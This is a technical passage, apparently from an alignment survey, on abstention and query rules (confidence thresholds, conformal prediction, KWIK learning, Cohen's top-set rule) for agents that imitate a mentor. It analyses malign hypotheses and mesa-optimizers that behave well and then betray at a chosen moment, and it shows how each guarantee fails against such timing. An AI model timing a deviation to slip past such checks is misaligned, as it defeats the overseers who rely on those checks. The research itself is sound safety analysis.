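Adjusting the agent's confidence to match its track record could even make things worse. In Case B, where the malign hypotheses deviate one at a time, the agent's preferred action is right thirty-nine times in a row, although its confidence falls from 97.5% to 60%. An operator who compared this record with the agent's confidence would conclude that the agent was underconfident and adjust its confidence upward. Its confidence would then be more likely to pass the threshold in a later round where several malign hypotheses deviated together.

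Calibration also concerns averages. A perfectly calibrated agent that acts at 99.9999% confidence will be wrong about once in a million actions, but calibration doesn't constrain which one. It doesn't require much knowledge either. Kalai and colleagues note that a language model can satisfy their measure of calibration by giving every possible string the same probability.

Even without an adversary, an adjustment to a model's confidence that works on one kind of question may fail on another. Moon took each model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted the estimates on one set of trivia questions, and applied a threshold to them on a second set. At a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than telling the models they could abstain.

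### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a popular way to get a guarantee from a predictor whose probabilities nobody trusts. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score for how badly a possible answer fits a case, for instance one minus the predictor's probability for that answer.
2. Compute the scores of the correct answers in some past cases, say 99 of them.
3. For a new case, keep every possible answer whose score would not be among the five worst of the resulting 100.
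4. Act if only one answer is left, and otherwise abstain.

The set of remaining answers contains the correct one with a probability of at least 95%. The proof assumes only that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely. The new case is then no more likely than any other to have one of the five worst scores. The guarantee covers the set, so the agent may be right in fewer than 95% of the rounds in which it acts.

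Conformal prediction looks promising for a contaminated prior because it allows an arbitrarily bad predictor. But Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, call exchangeability its foundation. A betrayal on a chosen date violates exchangeability because the predictor's scores come from one pattern of behavior before that date and another afterwards, so past cases no longer indicate how large the new score will be.

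Suppose instead that the trigger is a rare kind of input that can appear at any time. The data may then be exchangeable and the guarantee valid, but the guarantee limits only the average failure rate over all inputs. If one input in a thousand is a trigger, the predictor can fail on every trigger and stay well within its 5% allowance.

With n past cases, the method cannot guarantee a failure rate below 1/(n + 1) unless it keeps every possible answer, which means always abstaining. Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in a million therefore requires about a million past cases, roughly as many as the agent needed under Chow's rule.

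### When an adversary chooses the inputs

Goel and colleagues also studied failures of exchangeability caused by an adversary interfering with the data. In each round of their model, the adversary either lets the input come from a fixed distribution or injects one of its own choice. The learner answers yes or no, or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Labels are correct even for injected inputs, but the learner is never told which inputs were injected.

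The learner's total error is the number of its wrong answers plus the number of natural inputs on which it abstained. Abstaining on an injected input does not add to this total, because otherwise an adversary could increase it indefinitely by injecting difficult inputs.

The achievable error depends on how flexible the set of hypotheses is, for which there are two standard measures:

- The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. If they can do this for a group, they are said to shatter it.
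- The Littlestone dimension describes a game in which an adversary chooses each input after seeing the previous labels. It is the largest number of rounds for which the adversary can guarantee that both labels remain possible, whatever the earlier labels were.

The Littlestone dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. Suppose each hypothesis labels all numbers above some cut-off between 0 and 1 "yes" and the rest "no". The VC dimension is 1, because no cut-off gives "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger. The adversary can always pick a number halfway between the largest known "no" and the smallest known "yes", and a learner that has to answer may be wrong every time, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

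A learner that can abstain does much better. It abstains on inputs between the largest known "no" and the smallest known "yes" and answers the rest, so it never makes a mistake. A natural input falls into this gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than all earlier natural inputs on its side, which happens with probability at most 2/n for the nth natural input. Over a million rounds, the learner abstains on average on at most about 28 natural inputs, no matter how many inputs the adversary injects.

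This example shows why the VC dimension is the relevant measure. Only the adversary can produce the hard input sequences that the Littlestone dimension measures, and the learner can abstain on those without penalty. It is penalized for abstaining only on natural inputs, which are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the VC dimension determines how hard it is to learn from such draws.

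For more complicated sets of hypotheses, waiting for unanimity can mean abstaining on almost everything. Goel and colleagues therefore use a learner that can answer without unanimity, but it requires the distribution of natural inputs. It measures its remaining uncertainty by the probability that the surviving hypotheses shatter a few fresh natural inputs. Before answering, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain under each label. If both labels would leave at least 60% of the current uncertainty, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label that would leave more, so a wrong answer removes more than 40% of the uncertainty. With VC dimension d and T rounds, it makes at most about d² log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d natural inputs, on average.

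In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) reduced the limit on mistakes to the order of d log T. For d = 10 and T = 1 million rounds, the limit falls from about 1,400 mistakes to 480, with an average of at most two abstentions on natural inputs.

The learner must know the distribution to keep the total error this small. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, without this knowledge, an adversary can force the total error up to the order of √T, even if the VC dimension is 1. Their adversary divides the rounds into about √T blocks, each with its own distribution of inputs, and makes one block the natural one, but the learner can't tell which. Each abstention has about a 1/√T chance of falling in the natural block, and each answer has about a 1/√T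 chance of being wrong, so the expected errors over T rounds add up to roughly √T whatever the learner does.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, found the first method that works without this knowledge for every set of finite VC dimension, provided that the adversary fixes its injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then established the best possible worst-case trade-off against such an adversary. For any 0 ≤ a < 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to the order of T^a and its abstentions on natural inputs to the order of d·T^(1−a). If a is 0, the number of mistakes stops growing with T, but the learner may have to abstain in nearly every round. The dilemma of the cautious threshold therefore arises even when nobody has tampered with the hypotheses.

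All these results assume noiseless labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs and extends the approach to labels that are sometimes randomly wrong. A single conflicting label then no longer rules out a hypothesis, so the learner has to decide when it has enough evidence to do so. Heinzler proved error guarantees for the cut-off example, but not for hypothesis sets in general.

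### When the adversary is among the hypotheses

A malign hypothesis may cause harm through its influence on the agent's prediction, even in a round where the input is natural. This makes it a different threat from an adversary who injects inputs, because the hypothesis has no control over what the agent sees.

The guarantees for injected inputs carry over in one respect. They do not weaken when malign hypotheses hold a large share of the prior, because the guarantees hold whichever hypothesis in the set is true and do not depend on prior weights.

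However, they limit the number of mistakes and treat all mistakes as equally bad. In the example of the forty malign hypotheses, we can label each situation by whether a hypothesis departs from the mentor's action. In Case B, no hypothesis departs twice, so the set cannot shatter two situations. Its VC dimension and Littlestone dimension are both 1, and the same is true in Case A. By either measure, the problem is about as easy as a learning problem can be. A good learner will make at most one mistake, but in Case A that mistake is the catastrophe.

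The feedback also differs. Goel and colleagues let the learner see the correct label in every round, whereas an agent with a mentor has to ask for it. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) uses an earlier model in which the learner does not see the label if it abstains, just as a doctor who sends a patient elsewhere might never hear the diagnosis.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the situation with a mentor, because the learner sees the label only when it abstains. If the hypotheses not yet ruled out disagree, the learner abstains with a fixed probability p and otherwise follows one of them. A higher p exposes wrong hypotheses sooner but causes more abstentions. With N hypotheses and T rounds, setting p to √(N/T) keeps both the mistakes and the excess abstentions to about √(NT),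 apart from a logarithmic factor, even if the adversary chooses inputs and labels as it goes along.

With 41 hypotheses and a million rounds, p is about 0.64%. In Case A, the learner therefore has a 99.4% chance of not asking, and the rule then allows it to take the catastrophic action.

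## Thresholds on agreement: KWIK learning

With a confidence threshold of 100%, the agent acts only when every hypothesis with any weight left names the same action, because only then does the average prediction give that action a probability of 100%. Otherwise it asks. The surviving hypotheses' relative weights no longer matter. El-Yaniv and Wiener found this unanimity rule to be the best zero-error strategy when cases come from a fixed distribution. Most of the theory for cases chosen by an adversary comes from KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning.

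Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined KWIK learning as a game. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis from a set H, then presents cases in any order it likes. For each case, the learner either answers or abstains, under these conditions:

- Every answer must be within a tolerance τ (tau) of the truth. A single answer outside it fails the whole run, and the probability of a failed run must not exceed a chosen number q.
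- After abstaining, the learner sees the correct answer or a noisy sample of it. After answering, it sees nothing.
- The total number of abstentions must stay below a limit, ideally one that grows slowly with the size or complexity of H.

In the terms of Chow's rule, KWIK sets the penalty for a mistake infinitely higher than the penalty for an abstention. *Online Learning with Abstention* describes KWIK this way, apart from the difference in what the learner sees after it answers.

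Li and colleagues had reinforcement learning in mind, where a learner's choices determine which data it gets. In one of their examples, an agent travels repeatedly through a small network with three routes. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. After one trip along the middle route, an ordinary regression finds weights that fit the data so far and estimates a cost of 13 for the middle route and 14 for the top one. The agent then takes the middle route forever, although the top route costs only 12. A KWIK learner checks whether the costs it has observed determine the cost of each new road. For one road on the top route they do not, so the learner treats that cost as unknown and tries the road.

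An agent with a mentor can get stuck in the same way, because it learns about the mentor only when it asks.

### The enumeration algorithm

For a finite set of hypotheses and noiseless answers, Li and colleagues use a simple method called enumeration:

1. Start with all the hypotheses in H.
2. For each new case, collect the answers of all the remaining hypotheses.
3. If they agree, give that answer.
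4. If they disagree, abstain, observe the correct answer, and remove every hypothesis that gave a different one.

The learner never removes the true hypothesis, which always gives the correct answer, so the remaining hypotheses are right whenever they agree. When they disagree, the learner abstains and then removes at least one wrong hypothesis. The set starts with |H| members and always keeps at least one, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

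Suppose a bar has ten regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another particular customer is there to calm him down. A learner that memorized the outcome for every possible group of customers might need 1,024 observations. But there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 89 observations.

In the forty-hypothesis example, 41 hypotheses remain once the ordinary wrong ones have dropped out, so the agent will ask at most forty more times. In Case A, where all forty malign hypotheses deviate together, it asks once and removes them all. In Case B, where they deviate one at a time, it asks forty times, which is the maximum.

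The 99% confidence threshold gave the same results, but only because 99% was strict enough for that prior. The unanimity rule would behave the same way even if the malign hypotheses outweighed the truth by a factor of 2^100. To use it, the designer doesn't need to know δ, the prior weight of the truth, or ε, the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses.

The drawback is that any hypothesis, however implausible, can force a query, including the ordinary wrong ones. If a million of these share their 0.19 of the prior, the limit rises to over a million queries. In practice they might force only about twenty, if each answer removes half of them.

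With a prior over all programs, the rule would make the agent ask forever, because for any possible next action, some program fits the mentor's whole record and predicts that action. The designer therefore has to make the set of hypotheses finite first. One way is to discard every hypothesis whose prior weight is below a known lower bound on δ, which was the first step of a proposal Kosoy made in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If that bound is 0.01, at most 100 hypotheses can remain, because the weights sum to one, and the agent asks at most 99 times.

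Christiano thought the prior weight of a correct model of a human was probably below 2^(−10^14). The corresponding limit on queries has about 30 trillion digits. Cohen again answered that ordinary data would remove most of the wrong hypotheses first.

### Why the number of queries grows linearly

It is difficult to design a rule that stays safe with far fewer queries. Christiano's symmetric case, in which each of N hypotheses is the only one to disagree in one of N decisions, shows why.

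Suppose each of the N hypotheses is equally likely to be true. Each answer rules out only the dissenter, until the agent reaches the decision where the true hypothesis disagrees with the rest. If the agent follows the majority there without asking, the catastrophe happens. An agent that doesn't ask in 1% of the decisions therefore runs a 1% risk of catastrophe, and one that doesn't ask in half of them runs a 50% risk. Following the dissenter would be no better, since the dissenter is nearly always wrong.

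An agent that accepts no risk has to ask every time until it identifies the true hypothesis. With N hypotheses, this takes about N/2 queries on average and N − 1 at worst. A million hypotheses would take about half a million queries on average.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that no zero-mistake learner can improve on |H| − 1 if, for every group of two or more hypotheses, there is a case in which exactly one of them disagrees with the rest. Malign hypotheses that each deviate at a different time meet this condition.

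Bayesian prediction seems to do far better. If the predictor sees every outcome, its expected total error is at most ln(1/δ), a bound that Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag restate in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013). For a million equally weighted hypotheses, the bound is only 13.8.

As in Case A, though, nearly all of that error can occur in a single round. In the first decision of the symmetric case, the predictor loses about a millionth of a unit if the majority is right and all 13.8 units if the dissenter is right. The agent can't tell which decision will bring the large loss, so under the unanimity rule it has to ask whenever one is possible.

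Cohen noted in his reply to Christiano that a predictor loses even the logarithmic guarantee if it follows only its most probable hypothesis. It can make about 1/δ errors, since each error may rule out just one of the hypotheses ranked above the true one.

### Trading mistakes for abstentions

A learner abstains far less often if it may make a few mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues first allow one mistake. For each yes-or-no case, their learner counts how many hypotheses answer yes and how many answer no. If the minority has fewer than √|H| members, it answers with the majority, and otherwise it abstains.

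Before its first mistake, every abstention removes at least √|H| hypotheses, whichever side turns out to be wrong, so there can be at most √|H| abstentions. A mistake means that the truth was in the minority, which leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses. The learner then switches to enumeration and abstains at most another √|H| times, for a total of 2√|H|. Repeating the argument for k permitted mistakes gives a limit of

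(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)).

The problem resembles a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, one has to try every floor in turn. With two, one can skip floors until the first egg breaks and then try the skipped floors one by one, which takes at most 14 drops in a building with 100 floors. A permitted mistake is like an extra egg, and the solution to the puzzle reduces the limit for one mistake from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|).

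Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for any set of hypotheses. They measure it with an extended Littlestone dimension, which is the number of rounds in which an adversary can force a mistake or an abstention from a learner that must guarantee at most k mistakes.

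For each possible answer, the optimal learner supposes the answer is wrong and calculates the extended dimension of the hypotheses that would remain, with one fewer mistake allowed. For abstaining, it takes the worse of the two possible outcomes, with the number of mistakes allowed unchanged. It then chooses the option with the smallest value. For example, if H contains four cut-offs on a line, the adversary can force three such rounds when k = 0 but only two when k = 1.

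For a finite set, the extended dimension is at most the largest t that satisfies

1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of t. The table applies both results to a million hypotheses. Its first entry in the middle column comes from enumeration, and the last comes from simply following the majority, which at least halves the set with every mistake.

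| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions (Sayedi and colleagues) | Most mistakes and abstentions combined (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 20 | 0 | 19 |

Allowing one mistake reduces the number of abstentions by 998,000, but this is a terrible trade if a malign hypothesis determines what that mistake is.

In Sayedi and colleagues' example, each hypothesis answers "yes" in exactly one of 2^n cases and "no" in all the others. A learner allowed no mistakes may have to abstain 2^n − 1 times. If it is allowed one mistake, it answers "no" until it is wrong and never abstains. Christiano's symmetric case has the same structure if the question becomes "Is the lone dissenter right?", because the correct answer is "yes" in exactly one decision. An agent allowed one mistake will therefore follow the majority in every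 decision and ask nothing, and its one mistake will be the catastrophe.

In the forty-hypothesis example, √41 is about 6.4. In Case A, the true hypothesis is in a minority of one, so the agent follows the other forty.

A designer could allow mistakes only in rounds where little is at stake and require unanimity elsewhere. This would help eliminate ordinary wrong hypotheses with little harm. But an adversary has no reason to make malign hypotheses err in harmless rounds, so they would all survive until the dangerous rounds, where the limit is again one query per hypothesis.

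Sayedi and colleagues' learner also sees the correct answer in every round, so it knows when it has made its mistake and can remove the hypotheses responsible. An agent that hears from its mentor only when it asks may never find out that it made a mistake.

### Mentors who act at random

Enumeration assumes that the mentor's choice in each situation is fixed. If the mentor can choose differently in the same situation, the agent has to learn probabilities, and a single answer refutes only the hypotheses that gave it probability zero.

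Estimating even a single unknown probability takes many abstentions. To estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within τ, with a chance q of failure, Li and colleagues' learner abstains 1/(2τ²) × ln(2/q) times. With a 1% chance of failure, that is about 1,060 abstentions for an estimate within 0.05 of the truth and about 26,500 for one within 0.01.

Lattimore and colleagues showed that a Bayesian agent can meet the KWIK conditions for a finite set of K hypotheses about probabilities. The agent gives every hypothesis the same prior weight. It treats a hypothesis as plausible as long as the probability that hypothesis assigned to the record has never fallen below q times the probability assigned by the average prediction. The true hypothesis stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − q. In each round, the agent uses the average prediction if the predictions of all plausible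 hypotheses are close enough to it, and otherwise abstains.

Up to a constant factor, this agent abstains at most (K/τ²) × ln(K/q) times. With K = 41 hypotheses, a tolerance τ of 0.05 and a failure probability q of 1%, the formula gives about 136,000. Lattimore and colleagues remark that the limit grows this quickly with K only when one hypothesis at a time differs from the average, as in Case B. With unequal prior weights, the limit depends on the weight of the true hypothesis instead of on K, and the designer has to guess a lower bound for that weight. Their agent sees the outcome of every round, including those in which it answers.

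The tolerance allows some risk of harm. With τ = 0.05, each time the agent acts, it may have a chance of up to τ², or one in 400, of taking an action that the mentor would never take. Reducing that chance to one in a million requires a tolerance of 0.001, which multiplies the number of abstentions by 2,500.

### Large sets and missing truths

A KWIK learner can handle some infinite hypothesis sets with few abstentions. It needs at most n when the answer is a noiseless weighted sum of n known features, and at most three when the answer is the distance to an unknown point in a plane. Li and colleagues also describe a method for noisy weighted sums, but its limit on abstentions grows roughly as n³/τ⁴.

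Other simple sets are very hard for KWIK learners. Suppose each hypothesis outputs "yes" only when certain conditions, chosen from a list of n, all hold. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can learn this set with at most n + 1 of them, but a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For a list of 60 conditions, that is 61 mistakes or roughly a billion abstentions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) explains the asymmetry. Any KWIK learner can become a learner that always answers by guessing wherever it would have abstained, with at most one mistake per abstention, but no such conversion works in the other direction.

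Arbital's entry on reliable prediction concludes that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small finite set or a class of linear predictors, so they would be hard to prove for a large neural network.

An agent could try to save queries by looking for disagreements before they matter. *Active learning for opaque predictors* imagines a predictor that gives 50% probability to an adversarial hypothesis, which disagrees with the intended model only in a few strategically chosen situations. Feedback on any one of those situations would eliminate the hypothesis, so the aim is to find one early. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers a simplified version, in which one predictor is known to be good and the others may be "arbitrarily evil". Arbital warns that learners which choose their own questions may ask people weird ones.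 The search could also fail because a malign hypothesis might deviate only in a real emergency and answer correctly in any artificial test of one.

All these guarantees also require the true hypothesis to be in the set, and the unanimity rule can fail badly if it isn't. Suppose that in the first deviating round of Case B, the agent asks and the mentor mistakenly takes the action predicted by the one malign hypothesis that deviates. The agent then removes the true hypothesis and the other thirty-nine malign ones. Only the deviating hypothesis remains, so there can be no disagreement and the agent never asks again.

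Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that no algorithm can fully avoid this problem. They allowed the correct answers to differ from the set's best hypothesis up to l times. Even if the set contains only one hypothesis, a learner that abstains a limited number of times can be forced to make l mistakes. The next exception could come at any time, so the learner must either keep abstaining forever or eventually answer an exception wrongly.

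### A grain of truth

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) became interested in KWIK learning as a way to make advanced AI systems recognize when their training has not settled a question. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They illustrate it with an old story about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photos of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all the American ones from cloudy days, so the network learned to measure brightness instead. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would ask for help with the first sunny photo of an American tank.

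Taylor and colleagues liked that KWIK learning makes no assumption about where the cases come from, limits the number of queries and can avoid all critical errors. But they thought it needed significant work before it could apply to highly capable systems, because it handles only simple sets of hypotheses and assumes that the true hypothesis is among them. A variant that relaxes this assumption can need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features, even for linear hypotheses.

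Jessica Taylor, who gave the MIRI talk that quantified realizability, proposed a Bayesian alternative based on the same condition, which she called a "grain of truth". If Q is the agent's prior and P the better-informed one, then for every possible hypothesis f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k,

where k is now a fixed constant, unrelated to the number of permitted mistakes. The condition means that Q is a mixture, with a share 1/k of P and the rest made up of anything at all, including malign hypotheses. The agent should then do almost as well, on average over P, as if it had known P from the start.

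The condition limits how badly Q can underestimate a danger. Before any data come in, if Q gives an event probability x, P can give it a probability of at most kx. In the forty-hypothesis example, if P is certain of the truth, k is 100. Once the ordinary wrong hypotheses have dropped out, the factor falls to 81. In Case A, the agent gives a probability of only 1/81 to the possibility that the catastrophic action is wrong. Multiplied by 81, this is 100%, so the condition still allows the action to be certainly wrong. The condition rules out certain error only when the agent is more than 98.8% confident, which is the same boundary as for the confidence rule. A designer who knows k can work out how strict the threshold has to be, but knowing k doesn't by itself reduce the number of queries.

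Taylor reported initial results suggesting that an agent could do fairly well under this condition while avoiding catastrophes, at least in some cases, such as when it receives labels as it goes along. One of the posts that followed, *Online Learning 1*, describes her idea for a learner whose experts propose changes to the learner's predictions. This method limits the learner's total loss relative to the best expert's, but like the logarithmic bound for Bayesian prediction, it doesn't prevent a large loss in a single round.

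In a later personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, Taylor wrote that her line of thinking on inductive ambiguity "seems like a dead end", though she was not highly confident. One reason she gave for the whole research program's slow progress was that the researchers had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable without a strong intuition that solutions existed, and that for many of these problems it was unclear what would count as a solution.

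## Thresholds on posterior rank: conservative Bayesian agents

Under the unanimity rule, any hypothesis can trigger a query, however implausible it is. In their work on imitation, Cohen and colleagues proposed that only hypotheses ranked high enough in the posterior should be able to do so. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the cut-off. A smaller α makes the agent consider more hypotheses, so it is safer but queries more often.

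In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presented this rule as a way to limit what "mesa-optimizers" could accomplish. Mesa-optimizers are programs that arise inside a learning system and pursue their own goals, so they are one possible source of malign hypotheses.

### The top-set rule

In each round, the agent takes four steps:

1. Rank all hypotheses about the mentor by posterior weight, highest first.
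2. Keep each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.
4. Pick an action with those probabilities, and query the mentor with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose a driving agent has kept two hypotheses about its mentor. One predicts that the mentor will brake with probability 90% and steer with probability 10%. The other predicts 60% and 40%. The agent then brakes with probability 60%, steers with probability 10%, and asks the mentor with the remaining 30%.

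If both hypotheses predicted 90% and 10%, no probability would be left over and the agent would not ask. The rule therefore suits mentors who sometimes act at random. If a mentor tosses a coin between two equally good actions, the agent asks until its kept hypotheses agree on 50% for each action, then tosses a coin itself. Under a strict confidence rule, it would ask forever.

The agent never keeps more than 1/α hypotheses, because the nth-ranked hypothesis has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n. A hypothesis that drops out can return if those ranked above it lose weight.

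The rule uses each hypothesis's individual weight. With α = 0.0001, a million ordinary wrong hypotheses that share a total weight of 0.19 therefore can't force a query, even if they all dissent in the same round. But if the prior divides the truth among 1,000 equivalent programs with a weight of 0.00001 each, the agent may ignore all of them, although their combined weight is 0.01.

### The cut-off in the forty-hypothesis example

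Once the ordinary wrong hypotheses are eliminated, the forty malign hypotheses rank first through fortieth and the true hypothesis ranks last. The fortieth malign hypothesis has 1/40, or 2.5%, of the combined weight of the first forty, while the true hypothesis has 1/81, or about 1.2%, of the combined weight of all forty-one.

With α = 0.02, the agent keeps all forty malign hypotheses and drops the true one. In Case A, where the malign hypotheses all deviate together, the kept hypotheses agree on the catastrophic action, so the agent takes it with certainty. In Case B, where they deviate one at a time, one kept hypothesis disagrees with the others in each deviating round. Every action then has probability zero under at least one kept hypothesis, so the agent asks. After sixteen answers, only 24 malign hypotheses remain, and the true hypothesis returns to the kept set because its weight is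 now 1/49, just over 2%. The agent still asks in all forty deviating rounds.

With α = 0.01, the agent keeps the true hypothesis from the start. It asks once in Case A, where the answer eliminates all the malign hypotheses, and forty times in Case B.

| α | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/81 | One query, safe | Forty queries |
| Between 1/81 and 1/40 | Catastrophe | Forty queries |
| Between 1/40 and 1/3 | Catastrophe | From about 1/α to forty queries |
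| Above 1/3 | Catastrophe | Possibly a wrong action |

The first two rows match the confidence rule with thresholds above 98.8% and between 97.5% and 98.8%, respectively. A bold top-set agent does worse than a bold confidence agent, which never asks in Case B and is always right. If α is above 1/2, the top-set agent keeps only its top hypothesis and follows it even in the round where that hypothesis deviates, although the other forty disagree.

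So the top-set rule still faces the dilemma in this example. Its advantage is that its guarantees cover mentors who act at random, in an environment that can change over time and never resets. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the learner could start again after each attempt.

### How likely the truth is to stay

In the forty-hypothesis example, the mentor always does what the true hypothesis predicts, so that hypothesis never loses weight. If the mentor sometimes acts at random, the true hypothesis can lose weight through bad luck. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, construct an extreme case with two hypotheses. The true one gives the first outcome a probability of 5%, its rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.01, it has a 5% chance of falling to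 about 0.0005 and staying there.

Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on such bad luck:

probability that the truth stays in the kept set in every round ≥ 1 − α/δ

The proof tracks z = 1/(posterior weight of the truth), which starts at 1/δ. When the mentor chooses an action, Bayes' rule multiplies z by the action's probability under the average prediction divided by its probability under the truth. The mentor chooses each action with its true probability, so the true probabilities cancel in the expected value of this ratio. That leaves the sum of the average prediction's probabilities over the actions, which is at most 1, so z never rises in expectation.

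Bengio and colleagues compare z to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to profit. Suppose an investor bought it at 1/δ and planned to sell if it ever reached 1/α. If the chance of a sale were greater than α/δ, the investor would make money on average, which is impossible. So with probability at least 1 − α/δ, the posterior weight of the truth always stays above α. This keeps the truth in the set, because the combined weight in step 2 is never more than 1.

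With δ = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true hypothesis is kept with a probability of at least 99%. With α = 0.01, the theorem gives no guarantee, although that cut-off was safe in the example, where the mentor's choices were deterministic. The bound does not include ε, the total weight of the malign hypotheses.

### The bound on queries

Let θ be the probability that the agent asks in a given round, and let |A| be the number of available actions. Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected sum of θ³ over all rounds, without any time limit, is at most

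|A| × α⁻³ × (24/δ + 12).

The proof of this bound starts with the weighted average of the top n hypotheses. The squared errors of this average add up to at most 6/δ + 3 over the agent's lifetime. A kept hypothesis in nth place makes up at least a share α of the average, so it can't be far from the truth without moving the average away from it too. Converting the average's squared error into that of one hypothesis multiplies the bound by 1/α². The agent may keep up to 1/α hypotheses, which contributes the third factor of 1/α.

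The bound has cubes because the agent learns only when it asks. If the agent saw the mentor's choice in every round, the theorem would limit the sum of θ². Since it sees the choice only with probability θ, each squared disagreement is multiplied by θ.

The number of queries can be infinite even when the sum of cubes is finite. If θ were 1/√t in round t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the agent would ask about 2,000 times in the first million rounds and would never stop asking.

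With δ = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and two actions, the bound is

2 × 10¹² × 2,412 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁵.

In the forty-hypothesis example, θ is always either 0 or 1, so this number is a direct limit on queries. But the malign hypotheses cause at most forty queries, while an agent that asked once a second would take about 150 million years to reach the limit.

Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate. They describe their route to the proof as "fairly circuitous" and don't know whether a better bound exists. Because α has to be smaller than δ to be useful, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/δ⁴. If δ were one in a million and α were again a hundredth of δ, the bound would be about 4.8 × 10³¹. Reducing the risk of losing the truth from 1% to 0.1% would multiply the bound by another thousand.

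They suggest that a period of pre-training could help. The mentor makes N decisions in a row, and the resulting posterior becomes the new prior. If half of the hypotheses confidently predict one action and the other half predict another, a single decision nearly doubles the weight of the truth. The effective δ can then grow exponentially with N.

Their own worst case for this remedy is Case B, a set of hypotheses of similar weight, each of which disagrees with the truth in a different round. If pre-training ends before the first deviation, it removes only the ordinary wrong hypotheses and raises δ from 1/100 to 1/81. With α still a hundredth of δ, the bound falls only from 4.8 × 10¹⁵ to 2.1 × 10¹⁵. Even if the truth had almost all the weight after pre-training, the bound would be about 72 million, which again suggests that it is loose.

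### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The agent is meant to avoid events that its mentor would avoid. As long as the truth is in the kept set, step 3 never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor would. The agent can therefore make an action more likely only through its queries. The overall probability of an action, whether the agent or the mentor chooses it, is at most (1 + θ) times the probability that the mentor would give it.

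In the driving example, suppose the first hypothesis is true, so the mentor steers 10% of the time. The agent steers on its own with probability 10% and asks the mentor with probability 30%. When asked, the mentor steers 10% of the time, which adds 3 percentage points. The total probability of steering is 13%, exactly 1.3 times the mentor's 10%.

An action the mentor would never take has probability zero, and multiplying that by 1 + θ leaves it at zero. Such an action can happen only if the truth drops out of the kept set, so its probability over the agent's whole lifetime is at most α/δ. For the catastrophic action in Case A, with α = 0.0001, this bound is 1%. Setting α to 10⁻⁸ would lower it to one in a million but raise the query bound to 4.8 × 10²⁷.

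The guarantee is much weaker for events that the mentor might cause, because the factors of 1 + θ multiply over the rounds. Cohen and colleagues proved that an event that is extremely unlikely under the mentor stays unlikely under the agent. Over 1,000 rounds with the same numbers, however, their formula limits the event's probability under the agent to 1% only if the mentor's probability of causing it is below about 10^(−34,000,000). Simply bounding each factor by 2 gives a tighter limit over so few rounds, because the product is then at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

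The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that neither the mentor nor the environment may respond to whether the agent or the mentor chose an action. For example, if customers left when they learned that a machine was serving them, even a perfect imitator could not reproduce the mentor's results.

The rule can also restrain an agent that is not trying to imitate anyone. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues consider a system that maximizes reward but pays a penalty for departing from an imitation of a trusted person. If the imitator uses the average prediction of all its hypotheses, the system can exploit strange possibilities that the average gives a small probability. If the imitator uses the top-set rule instead and the truth is in the kept set, it gives no action a higher probability than the trusted person would. The penalty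 is then at least as strict as one based on the person's actual policy. The system must also be able to decline to act, because the imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1.

### A travel agency with half a million hypotheses

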